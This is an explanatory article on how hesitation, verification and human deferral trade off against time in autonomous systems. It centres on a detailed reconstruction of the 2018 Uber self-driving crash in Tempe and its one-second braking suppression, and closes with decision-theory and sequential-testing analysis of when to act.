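# Hesitation and Action Suppression in Time-Critical Autonomous Systems

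## Why waiting can be dangerous: the basic ideas

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each move. Designers often build in some hesitation. The software may delay an action until more data arrive, pass the decision to a person, or stop the machine when its readings conflict. These measures guard against wrong actions, and they work well when there is time for them.

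A program that drafts emails might hold each one until its owner approves it. If the owner is at lunch, the email goes out an hour late and usually nobody is worse off. A car closing on a pedestrian at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so each second of waiting leaves 14 metres less for braking. The harm that builds up while a decision remains unmade is the wait cost. It is close to zero for the email but rises steeply for the car, and after two or three seconds it may be too late for any decision to help.

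### Three kinds of waiting

Some systems wait to gather more evidence. One radar echo or camera frame can be noise, so designers often require the software to detect a hazard several times in a row before it reacts. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup emergency brake that can brake only after several consecutive scans agree. Designers can also set a suppression window, a fixed period after detection during which the system withholds its planned action. Uber's test vehicle had one when it struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

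A danger may also go away by itself, as when the pedestrian steps back or the crossing car brakes. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) gives this as the reason for delaying gentle first-stage braking until the time to collision (the time until impact if neither party changes speed or direction) falls to a limit such as 2 seconds. The earlier the system brakes, the more likely the situation would have changed anyway. But gentle braking needs a long distance to stop a fast car, and the limit applies even when it leaves too little room to avoid the crash.

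Deferral means handing a decision to a person, or waiting for a person's answer before acting. When someone is in the driver's seat, the system usually defers by issuing a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the "levels" of driving automation, gives the example of a car whose radar fails. The car signals the driver and keeps driving for "several seconds" while slowing down, so that the driver can take over in an orderly way. A driverless car has nobody on board to signal, so its operator may instead offer remote assistance, meaning advice or confirmation from a person elsewhere who does not steer.

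The machine can also stop until the situation clears. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Stopping gave the assistant time to check, but it left the car standing in a traffic lane.

When a car cannot continue its trip, engineers want it to reach a minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE's definition is nearly the same, and its notes allow the car either to stop in its current path or to leave the traffic lanes first. A car can therefore meet the definition without reaching the lowest-risk state available.

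A post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes two meanings engineers give the term. The first is the best state the car can reach with whatever still works. The second is the state one should expect it to reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring faults in the driving system itself. Suppose a collision with a deer knocks out critical sensors, and the car stops in its lane because the software can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That may be the best attainable state, but it falls short of the expected one, since a working system would have reached the shoulder. If a broken driveshaft had stranded the car instead, stopping in the lane would satisfy both meanings.

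The terminology is still changing. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Documents connected with those rules use the more modest term "mitigated" risk condition. The guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* still lists a stop in lane as a possible end state, along with stops on the shoulder, at a highway exit and in the nearest parking spot.

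### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is the detection of a hazard that is not there or is not dangerous, and a miss is a failure to act on a real one. Emergency-braking software reduces its sensor data to a measure of danger and brakes when that measure crosses a threshold. Harmless things sometimes score high and dangerous things sometimes score low, so raising the threshold prevents some false alarms but causes more misses, while lowering it does the reverse. As long as the sensors and processing stay the same, the overlap between the two groups' scores also stays the same, and the designer can only choose where to set the threshold. Better sensors shrink the overlap, but Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) warned in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that practical constraints make perfect detection hard to reach.

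*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, describes a braking rule that at first triggered too easily. The developers replayed logged camera frames through the rule. With the first settings, it triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 sampled runs in which nothing was wrong. Most of those false alarms came from cars parked along the curb. The software draws a rectangle around each vehicle it finds, and when the camera views a parked car at an angle, the corners of the rectangle stick out into the planned path. Shrinking the rectangles prevents many of these alarms but also trims the edge of a car that really is in the way.

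The backup brake in the *Corridor-Based Monitoring* paper is cautious about braking. In tests with traffic crossing the vehicle's path, it commanded braking in only 799 (1.12%) of the 71,497 trials that needed none, but it missed 24.2% of the collisions that braking could have avoided. The brake is a last resort behind a main driving system, which should already have dealt with any crossing that stays visible for several scans. Its miss rate would be hard to defend if it were the vehicle's only brake.

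False alarms are more of a problem than these percentages suggest because real hazards are rare. Suppose that one crossing in a thousand would end in an avoidable collision, and apply the same rates to 100,000 crossings. The brake would catch about 76 of the 100 real hazards, but it would also stop for about 1,120 of the 99,900 harmless crossings, or about 1% of them. About 15 of every 16 stops would then be unnecessary.

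The timing of a warning involves the same trade-off. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, Jones points out that an earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensors were wrong or the hazard has since gone away. Drivers who get many unnecessary warnings come to trust the system less, so false alarms can contribute to later misses.

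How much a false alarm should count is a separate question from how often it happens, and a scoring rule can decide it implicitly. In the challenge that *GatedVLA* entered, a car loses no safety points when another vehicle hits it from behind, although on a real road such a collision could injure people in both cars. The developers acknowledge that this scoring rewards conservative braking.

### The time budget

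Time to collision is the usual starting point for working out how long a system has to act. For a car approaching something straight ahead, the European Commission defines it as the distance divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing 60 metres ahead has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

That figure makes the situation look safer than it is, because the car needs room to stop. If the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 16 metres, so braking has to begin about 1.1 seconds before the car would otherwise hit. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) uses the term "time-to-brake threshold" for the last point at which braking can still avoid the crash.

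The time budget is the time between detecting a hazard and the last moment at which action still helps. It does not include the time detection takes. The last useful moment depends on how the action physically takes effect. In braking, brake pressure must first build up, and the vehicle then needs its full stopping distance. Verification, transfer to a human and the decision itself must all fit within the time budget.

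Here is the same car with an illustrative figure for each part. None of them looks careless.

| Step | Time taken | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes into view | – | 60 m |
| Detection | 0.3 s | 55.5 m |
| Verification | 1.0 s | 40.5 m |
| Transfer to a human | 1.5 s | 18 m |
| Decision | 0.5 s | 10.5 m |
| Brake pressure builds | 0.2 s | 7.5 m |

The car needs 16 metres to stop but has only 7.5, so it hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. It had about 2.4 seconds to begin braking, but verification, transfer and decision together took 3.0. It would be hard to name the step at fault, because the car would have stopped with 6 metres to spare without the verification, or with nearly 14 if only the transfer had been removed. Separate teams could have designed and approved each step correctly by their own standards.

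(Late braking still does some good, since 39 km/h is a better speed to be hit at than 54. The budget here runs to the last moment at which the car can stop in time.)

The budget in this example follows from a short formula:

budget = d/v − v/(2a) − t₁ − t₂

Here d is the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view, v the car's speed, a its braking deceleration, t₁ the detection time and t₂ the time the brakes need to build pressure. A higher speed reduces the budget both because the car reaches the pedestrian sooner and because it needs longer to stop. At 72 km/h the budget falls from 2.4 seconds to 1.1. At 36 km/h it grows to 4.8 seconds, which is enough for every step in the table.

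Some checks are fast. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), a camera confirms what the radar has found by examining only the relevant patch of the image, and processing that patch takes 0.12 milliseconds on average. Checks take longer when they have to wait for new data, such as several more scans or another second of the pedestrian's path. Involving a person takes even longer. The European regulation counts braking for an emerging hazard among the functions that work over milliseconds, and lane choice and overtaking among those that work over seconds. Bringing a person into an emergency stop moves it from milliseconds to seconds.

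Such overruns also appear in reconstructions of real crashes. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system* simulated situations from GIDAS, a German crash database, to find out why automatic braking started too late. Sometimes the system detected the other vehicle too late, for instance because something blocked the view. In other cases, a rule delayed braking because the driver could still have steered clear, or because a limit on early braking lasted past the last useful moment. Better sensors would help with late detection, but designers built in the other two delays on purpose.

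### Levels of automation and the meaning of silence

Designers usually describe how much of a decision belongs to the machine using levels of automation that go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. These levels, which are separate from SAE's driving levels, run from a human doing everything to a computer acting alone. In the version that SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, gives for air traffic control, the computer at level 4 recommends one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts, then informs the human.

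Some researchers criticize the scale as a theory of how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models like it may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that their predictions often don't match what happens in practice. The scale is still useful as a vocabulary, especially for describing the step from level 5 to level 6.

Suppose the computer proposes to brake and the human does not reply. The car brakes at level 6 but not at level 5. The human may have looked and agreed, been looking at a phone, or never received the message. The software receives the same input in each case, so its designer has to decide beforehand how it will treat silence. A system's default action is what it does if no decision arrives in time. Every system that waits for an answer has one, even if nobody wrote it down, because continuing as before is also a default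 action.

For the email program, the sensible default is to do nothing, because an unsent email can go out tomorrow. The European regulation also places human approval where delay does little harm. When the vehicle is at a standstill, an operator on board may confirm a manoeuvre the system proposes, and a remote operator may do the same if it is safe. SAE's document shows a different default for a takeover request that gets no response, in which the car stops in its lane.

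However, a veto period is also a wait, so it has to fit within the time budget. If the human in the earlier example has 2 seconds to object, 0.4 seconds remain for everything else.

### Four views

Engineers, regulators and researchers disagree about what a machine should do when it has only seconds to act, and most of their positions fall into four groups. The first is that the machine should verify before it acts, and brake only when a real hazard is probable enough to justify the harm a false alarm can do. The second is that a human should decide, because a person can understand an unfamiliar scene and answer for the outcome. The third is that the machine should act by itself when time is short, because the chance to act would pass before it could finish checking or asking a human. The fourth is that the machine may wait if it has a deadline and a default action to take when the deadline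 passes, and if it uses the wait to gain time, for example by slowing down.

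## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the driving system and installed it in a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle. An Uber employee, the "operator", sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The car was on its second lap of an established test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes.

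The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's log, video of the operator and Uber's explanation of its design. The fullest account of the crash is its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail.

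### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and crossing the left-turn lanes. From then on the car tracked her mainly by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (by radar) | No path predicted |
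| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
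| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The speed falls gently towards the end because the car was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg.

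The sensors worked, and the log contains no faults. The problem was how the software predicted movement. It assigned each object a goal based on its type, so it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It also used the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded that history and treated the object as new. An object reclassified as unknown had neither a history nor a goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

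The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each change erased the evidence that she was moving across the road. Even when a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal the software assigned to her led to a wrong prediction. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it classified her as a vehicle and predicted that she would travel up the left lane. At 2.5 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle and predicted the same path. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept predicting that she would either stand still or travel alongside the car.

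The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber had given pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only while it continued to classify that person as a pedestrian. This was a strange gap in a system for city streets, since Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

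At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to pass it on the right. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered towards where she was heading. The software could treat this plan as safe only by assuming that the object was stationary. Three-tenths of a second later, it again classified the object as a bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and there was no room left to steer around it. The system then registered an emergency, 4.4 seconds after the radar had first detected her.

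### The rule for emergencies

Uber classed a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration or braking changes, so the second limit restricted how quickly braking could increase. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so Uber's limits also left more than a fifth of the car's braking force unused.

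When the system detected an emergency, it withheld its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over. However, the car gave no alert when the second began, so it did not prompt an operator who had missed the danger to look up.

If the situation was still hazardous and the maximum allowed braking could prevent the collision, the car then braked, up to that maximum. If the maximum was not enough, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact it could no longer avoid.

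Together, these conditions nearly ruled out hard braking in a real emergency. A situation counted as an emergency only if the car could no longer prevent the crash while staying within the limits. A second later, at Tempe's speed, the car would be about 19 metres closer and would need to brake even harder. Unless the hazard moved out of the way or the first reading was wrong, the system would sound the alert and slow the car gradually. The design therefore relied almost entirely on the operator, whom Uber regarded as the main safeguard in an emergency.

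Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the suppression because it worried that false alarms would lead to "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The worry was reasonable for software that could change its classification of one object several times in a second. The NTSB gives no separate reason why the system was designed not to soften an unavoidable crash, but the same worry might explain it, since an object that seems to appear too close to avoid may well be a sensing error.

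Uber's crash record also gives the worry some support. Between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end crashes and 8 sideswipes. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the remaining two incidents, a pedestrian damaged a stopped Uber car.

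A team looking at that list would probably have worried more about being hit from behind than about hitting someone. But the NTSB does not say how many of the 25 rear-end crashes followed sudden braking, let alone braking for a false alarm, and drivers also run into cars waiting at traffic lights. Uber could learn from the record which crashes were common, but very little about a rare event such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a car traveling at 45 mph.

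### What immediate braking could have done

How much difference did the second make? The estimates below are the author's own arithmetic from the logged speeds, not the NTSB's.

When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. It covered about 18.7 metres during the second of suppression and another 3.6 metres in the final 0.2 seconds, so it had about 22.3 metres left. For constant braking that takes effect at once, the speed at impact follows from

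v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is the initial speed, a the deceleration and d the distance. At 7 m/s², this gives 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3, or about 60. The square root is 7.8 metres per second, so the car would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph.

The jerk limit prevented Uber's software from braking like that. While braking is still increasing, the speed after t seconds is v₀ − jt²/2 and the distance covered is v₀t − jt³/6, where j is the jerk. At 5 m/s³, the car reaches Herzberg after about 1.24 seconds, before braking reaches its permitted maximum. By then the car has slowed by less than 4 metres per second, and it hits her at about 35 mph.

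After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The brakes would then need only 0.35 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², leaving more than 15 metres to brake at that rate.

| Braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 39 mph |
| 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| 7 m/s², built up at 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
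| 9 m/s² at once | stops about 1.6 m short |

The last row is a physical limit rather than a realistic outcome. If the brakes took even a tenth of a second to respond, the car would use up the spare distance and hit her at low speed.

These estimates assume that the car was not slowing when the emergency braking began, but it was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for its turn. If the braking built up from that rate, the speed in the second row would be about 31 mph instead of 35. The estimates also assume that Herzberg stayed in one place. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by more than 0.4 seconds, and she might have walked part of the way clear.

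Every row that stays within Uber's 7 m/s² limit shows a collision, so the software would not have braked hard even without the pause. Removing the pause alone would only have started the alert and the gradual slowdown one second earlier.

If Uber had dropped both the pause and the rule against braking only to mitigate a crash, the old jerk limit would still have held the reduction in impact speed to about 4 mph, or perhaps 8. Dropping the rule and the jerk limit but keeping the pause would have helped even less, because the car would have had only 3.6 metres left when it was free to brake. Even braking instantly at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph. A large reduction required changing all three: with no pause, braking allowed for mitigation and the later jerk limit, the car would have hit her at 23 mph, with about a third of the energy of the actual crash.

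Late recognition was the larger failure if the standard is avoiding the crash altogether. Until about 2.2 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped within Uber's own limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk. Had the software predicted Herzberg's path by then, the situation would not have counted as an emergency, and the suppression would not have started. The software recognised the danger about a second too late. The pause, the jerk limit and the design decision not to mitigate then prevented the car from making much use of the 22 metres it had left.

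Full braking had to start just over 1.1 seconds before impact at the latest. That left a time budget of nearly 4.5 seconds from the first radar detection, but the software took 4.4 seconds to recognise a collision course. A one-second check would have fitted easily near the start of that period, but when the check began, less than a tenth of a second remained.

### The brakes that were switched off

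The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without driver input when it detects an imminent collision. Both were active when a person drove the car, but they switched off whenever Uber's software took control.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so one system could easily misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system should have priority.

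Volvo simulated how its factory system would have responded in Tempe. It created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. The simulated car detected her as a collision threat at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

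The results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, the pedestrian and cyclist function worked at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that at 1.4 seconds. The NTSB also gives the largest speed reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, but slowing from 43 mph to less than 10 mph would take a reduction of more than 33 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

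Physical tests support the general result, though they don't confirm the exact numbers. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB wrote only that the standard Volvo "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

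The simulated Volvo's simple driver-assistance system started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, although Uber's test car had a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. The driver-assistance system would still have had a much better chance of saving Herzberg because it was allowed to brake hard immediately, even if braking might only soften the impact.

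### The operator

Uber required the operator to watch both the road and the system, with hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and to take over in an emergency. It also prohibited operators from using phones and could dismiss them for using one.

However, video from inside the car shows that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before the crash. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue, on the previous lap. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds.

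The operator looked down for the last time about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up again about 1 second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Records from the streaming services show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators communicated with the driving system, but its data show no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

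An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. To test how early a driver could have seen Herzberg, the police stood an officer of similar height, in similar dark clothes and with a bicycle, at the edge of the road at night. The officer driving the Volvo could see the stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres) before the impact site. The test overstates how early an ordinary driver would have seen her, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But the NTSB found that nothing blocked the operator's view during the last 5.6 seconds before impact and that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path sufficiently.

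The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. This estimate accounts for the road layout. When radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers do not usually look outside their own lane, so even a careful driver might have missed her. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, just as she stepped into the lane on its left. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment could have stopped in time. Counting from the first radar detection, the driver would have had 3.5 seconds to brake.

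The estimate looks cautious. It seems to be the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop, but a braking car covers less ground in those seconds than one that keeps its speed. If the calculation uses distances instead, the driver would have had more than 2.5 seconds after the curve.

An alert at the start of the suppression would not have helped this operator much. She looked up about 0.2 seconds after the suppression started and took about another second to move the wheel. If she had also taken about a second to respond to an alert, she would have acted roughly 0.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo warning, which came 2.5 seconds before impact in the simulation, would have been far more useful. With the same one-second response, she would have acted 1.5 seconds before impact, when full braking could still have stopped the car.

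The operator broke Uber's rules by watching television, but Uber had made this easier to do. Until autumn 2017 its test cars carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The change removed a colleague who could have helped watch the road and would have noticed the operator watching television.

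Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings. From April 2017 to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. These violations should have warned the company that its main safeguard was unreliable. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this operator before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails.

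### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and supervise the software because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It named three contributing failures by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing, as contributing factors.

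That statement does not mention the suppression window. The NTSB discussed it separately and was fairly mild about the pause itself. It wrote that briefly suppressing a planned movement "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because a developing system will make errors such as false alarms. It objected more to combining the pause with the restriction on braking to mitigate a crash, because together they removed layers of protection. In its formal finding, which covers only the braking restriction, the NTSB concluded that preventing emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

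The arithmetic supports the NTSB's view that the pause and the refusal have to be judged together. It also shows that, under the old jerk limit, permission to mitigate would have made only a small difference in Tempe. The NTSB describes that limit but does not single it out in its findings, so a reader who knew only the findings might expect a large difference.

Accounts from 2018 often differ from this one because they rely on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*. The agency released that report two months after the crash with a warning that it might need correction, and the final report changed several points.

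| Point | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph | 5.6 seconds, at 44 mph |
| First classification | Unknown object | Vehicle |
| Emergency recognised | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Braking that counted as an emergency | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s², or jerk above 5 m/s³ |
| Uber's emergency braking | Not enabled | Suppressed for one second, then available only if it could prevent the crash |
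| Alert to the operator | The system was not designed to give one | None at the start of suppression; a sound 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Phones | Operator said neither was in use | Records show video streaming on her personal phone |
| Lighting | Streetlights did not directly illuminate the crossing point | Streetlights lit her path well enough for the operator to see her |

The most important correction to the preliminary report is that Uber's own software could brake, but had a rule that delayed emergency braking and then usually prevented it. The preliminary report had said that Uber turned emergency braking off to avoid erratic behaviour. Volvo's AEB was a separate system, which was off because of conflicts with Uber's system over radar and brake commands. Fortune (2018) blurred the two when it reported that the car's "automatic braking system was disabled".

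### Changes and the criminal case

Uber stopped all its public-road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had removed the suppression window, after first shortening it and testing the effect. The software could now brake in an emergency even when braking would only reduce the force of the impact, and its jerk limit was four times as high. It kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and it included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Volvo's warning and AEB stayed on. The company also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's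 seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If so, better prediction alone would have prevented the crash with gentle braking, and the emergency rule would not have mattered. But Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they revised the software, so this result is weak evidence that the software would handle another unusual pedestrian correctly.

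Uber also told the NTSB that, at speeds of up to 25 mph, removing the pause had not increased false alarms or the hard braking they cause. Uber had originally added the pause to limit false alarms, so this suggests that there were other ways to limit them. It doesn't show that Uber could have safely removed the pause in Tempe in March 2018. The software had improved in several ways at once, the test route was one short loop, and the NTSB gives no counts. The low speed also left more time to react, since a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph but about 29 metres from 45 mph.

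Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 the prosecutor handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but wanted the police to investigate the operator further. Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account, saying that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the two versions. The defence also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her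 out without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

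## The view that the machine should verify before it acts

Uber delayed its emergency braking because it was concerned about how the car would react to a false alarm. Many designers of emergency systems share that concern, and the crash in Tempe does not show that it is unfounded. Sensors make mistakes, and when real hazards are rare, most alarms are false, as with the backup brake described earlier.

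Even a correct alarm may not require treatment, since some abnormal heart rhythms stop on their own after a few seconds. If a machine always acts immediately, nobody can tell which emergencies would have ended without treatment, and those treatments look like rescues in its log. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review of wearable defibrillators, points out that ending a dangerous rhythm shows that the treatment worked technically, but not that the patient would otherwise have died.

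Emergency actions can also injure people. A hard stop can cause a rear-end crash, and a shock to the heart is painful and can set off a dangerous rhythm. If the machine has time to collect another second of data, and that data would show whether the hazard is real, acting without it seems reckless.

### How sure the machine has to be

Verifying does not have to mean waiting for certainty. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, L_false the loss from acting on a false alarm, and L_miss the loss from failing to act on a real hazard. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and not acting has an expected loss of p × L_miss. The machine should act when the second figure is larger, which means when

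p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, the machine should act on a 1% chance. L_miss includes only the harm that action would prevent. If braking could prevent only half the harm of a crash, L_miss would be half as large and the 1% threshold would rise to about 2%.

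The formula weakens one popular argument for hesitation, which is that most alarms are false. Even if only one alarm in 16 is right, acting on an alarm is still the better choice if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Anyone who makes this argument therefore also needs to estimate how much harm the false alarms do.

### When another look is worth the time

The machine can also wait and look again. This is worthwhile only if the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the value of the options lost in the meantime.

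Suppose that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, a miss causes a loss of 99, and the hazard has a 5% chance of being real. The expected loss is 0.95 from acting now and 4.95 from doing nothing. A perfect check would eliminate false alarms, but if the hazard is real, the delay causes some extra harm, c. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.05c, which is below 0.95 as long as c is less than 19. So a perfect check is worth waiting for if the delay causes less than about a fifth of the harm that immediate action would have prevented.

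In practice, checks are sometimes wrong. If this check is right 95% of the time, for both real and false hazards, the limit on c falls from 19 to about 14.

If the hazard has a 20% chance of being real, the same check is useless even if it takes no time. After an all-clear, the probability would still be 1.3%, above the 1% threshold, so the machine should act whatever the result. A designer can avoid a lot of pointless delay by asking whether any result of a check would change what the machine does.

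The harm a delay does also depends on when it happens. During Uber's one-second window, the car covered more than four-fifths of the distance it had left before impact, so even a perfect check would have had to prevent a great deal of harm to justify the delay.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald formalized the idea of observing until you are sure enough during the Second World War. After each observation, his sequential probability ratio test computes how much more likely that observation would be if the hazard were real than if it were not, and multiplies this ratio into a running product. The machine acts if the product rises above an upper limit, dismisses the hazard if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation.

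For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald set the upper limit at about (1 − β)/α and the lower limit at about β/(1 − α). With both rates at 1%, the limits are 99 and 1/99.

A camera might report a pedestrian in 90% of frames when one is there and in 20% when nobody is. Each positive frame then multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of a pedestrian by 4.5, and each negative frame divides it by 8. Four positive frames in a row raise the ratio to 410, so the machine acts, while three negative frames lower it to 1/512, so the machine continues without acting. The decision takes longer when positive and negative frames are mixed.

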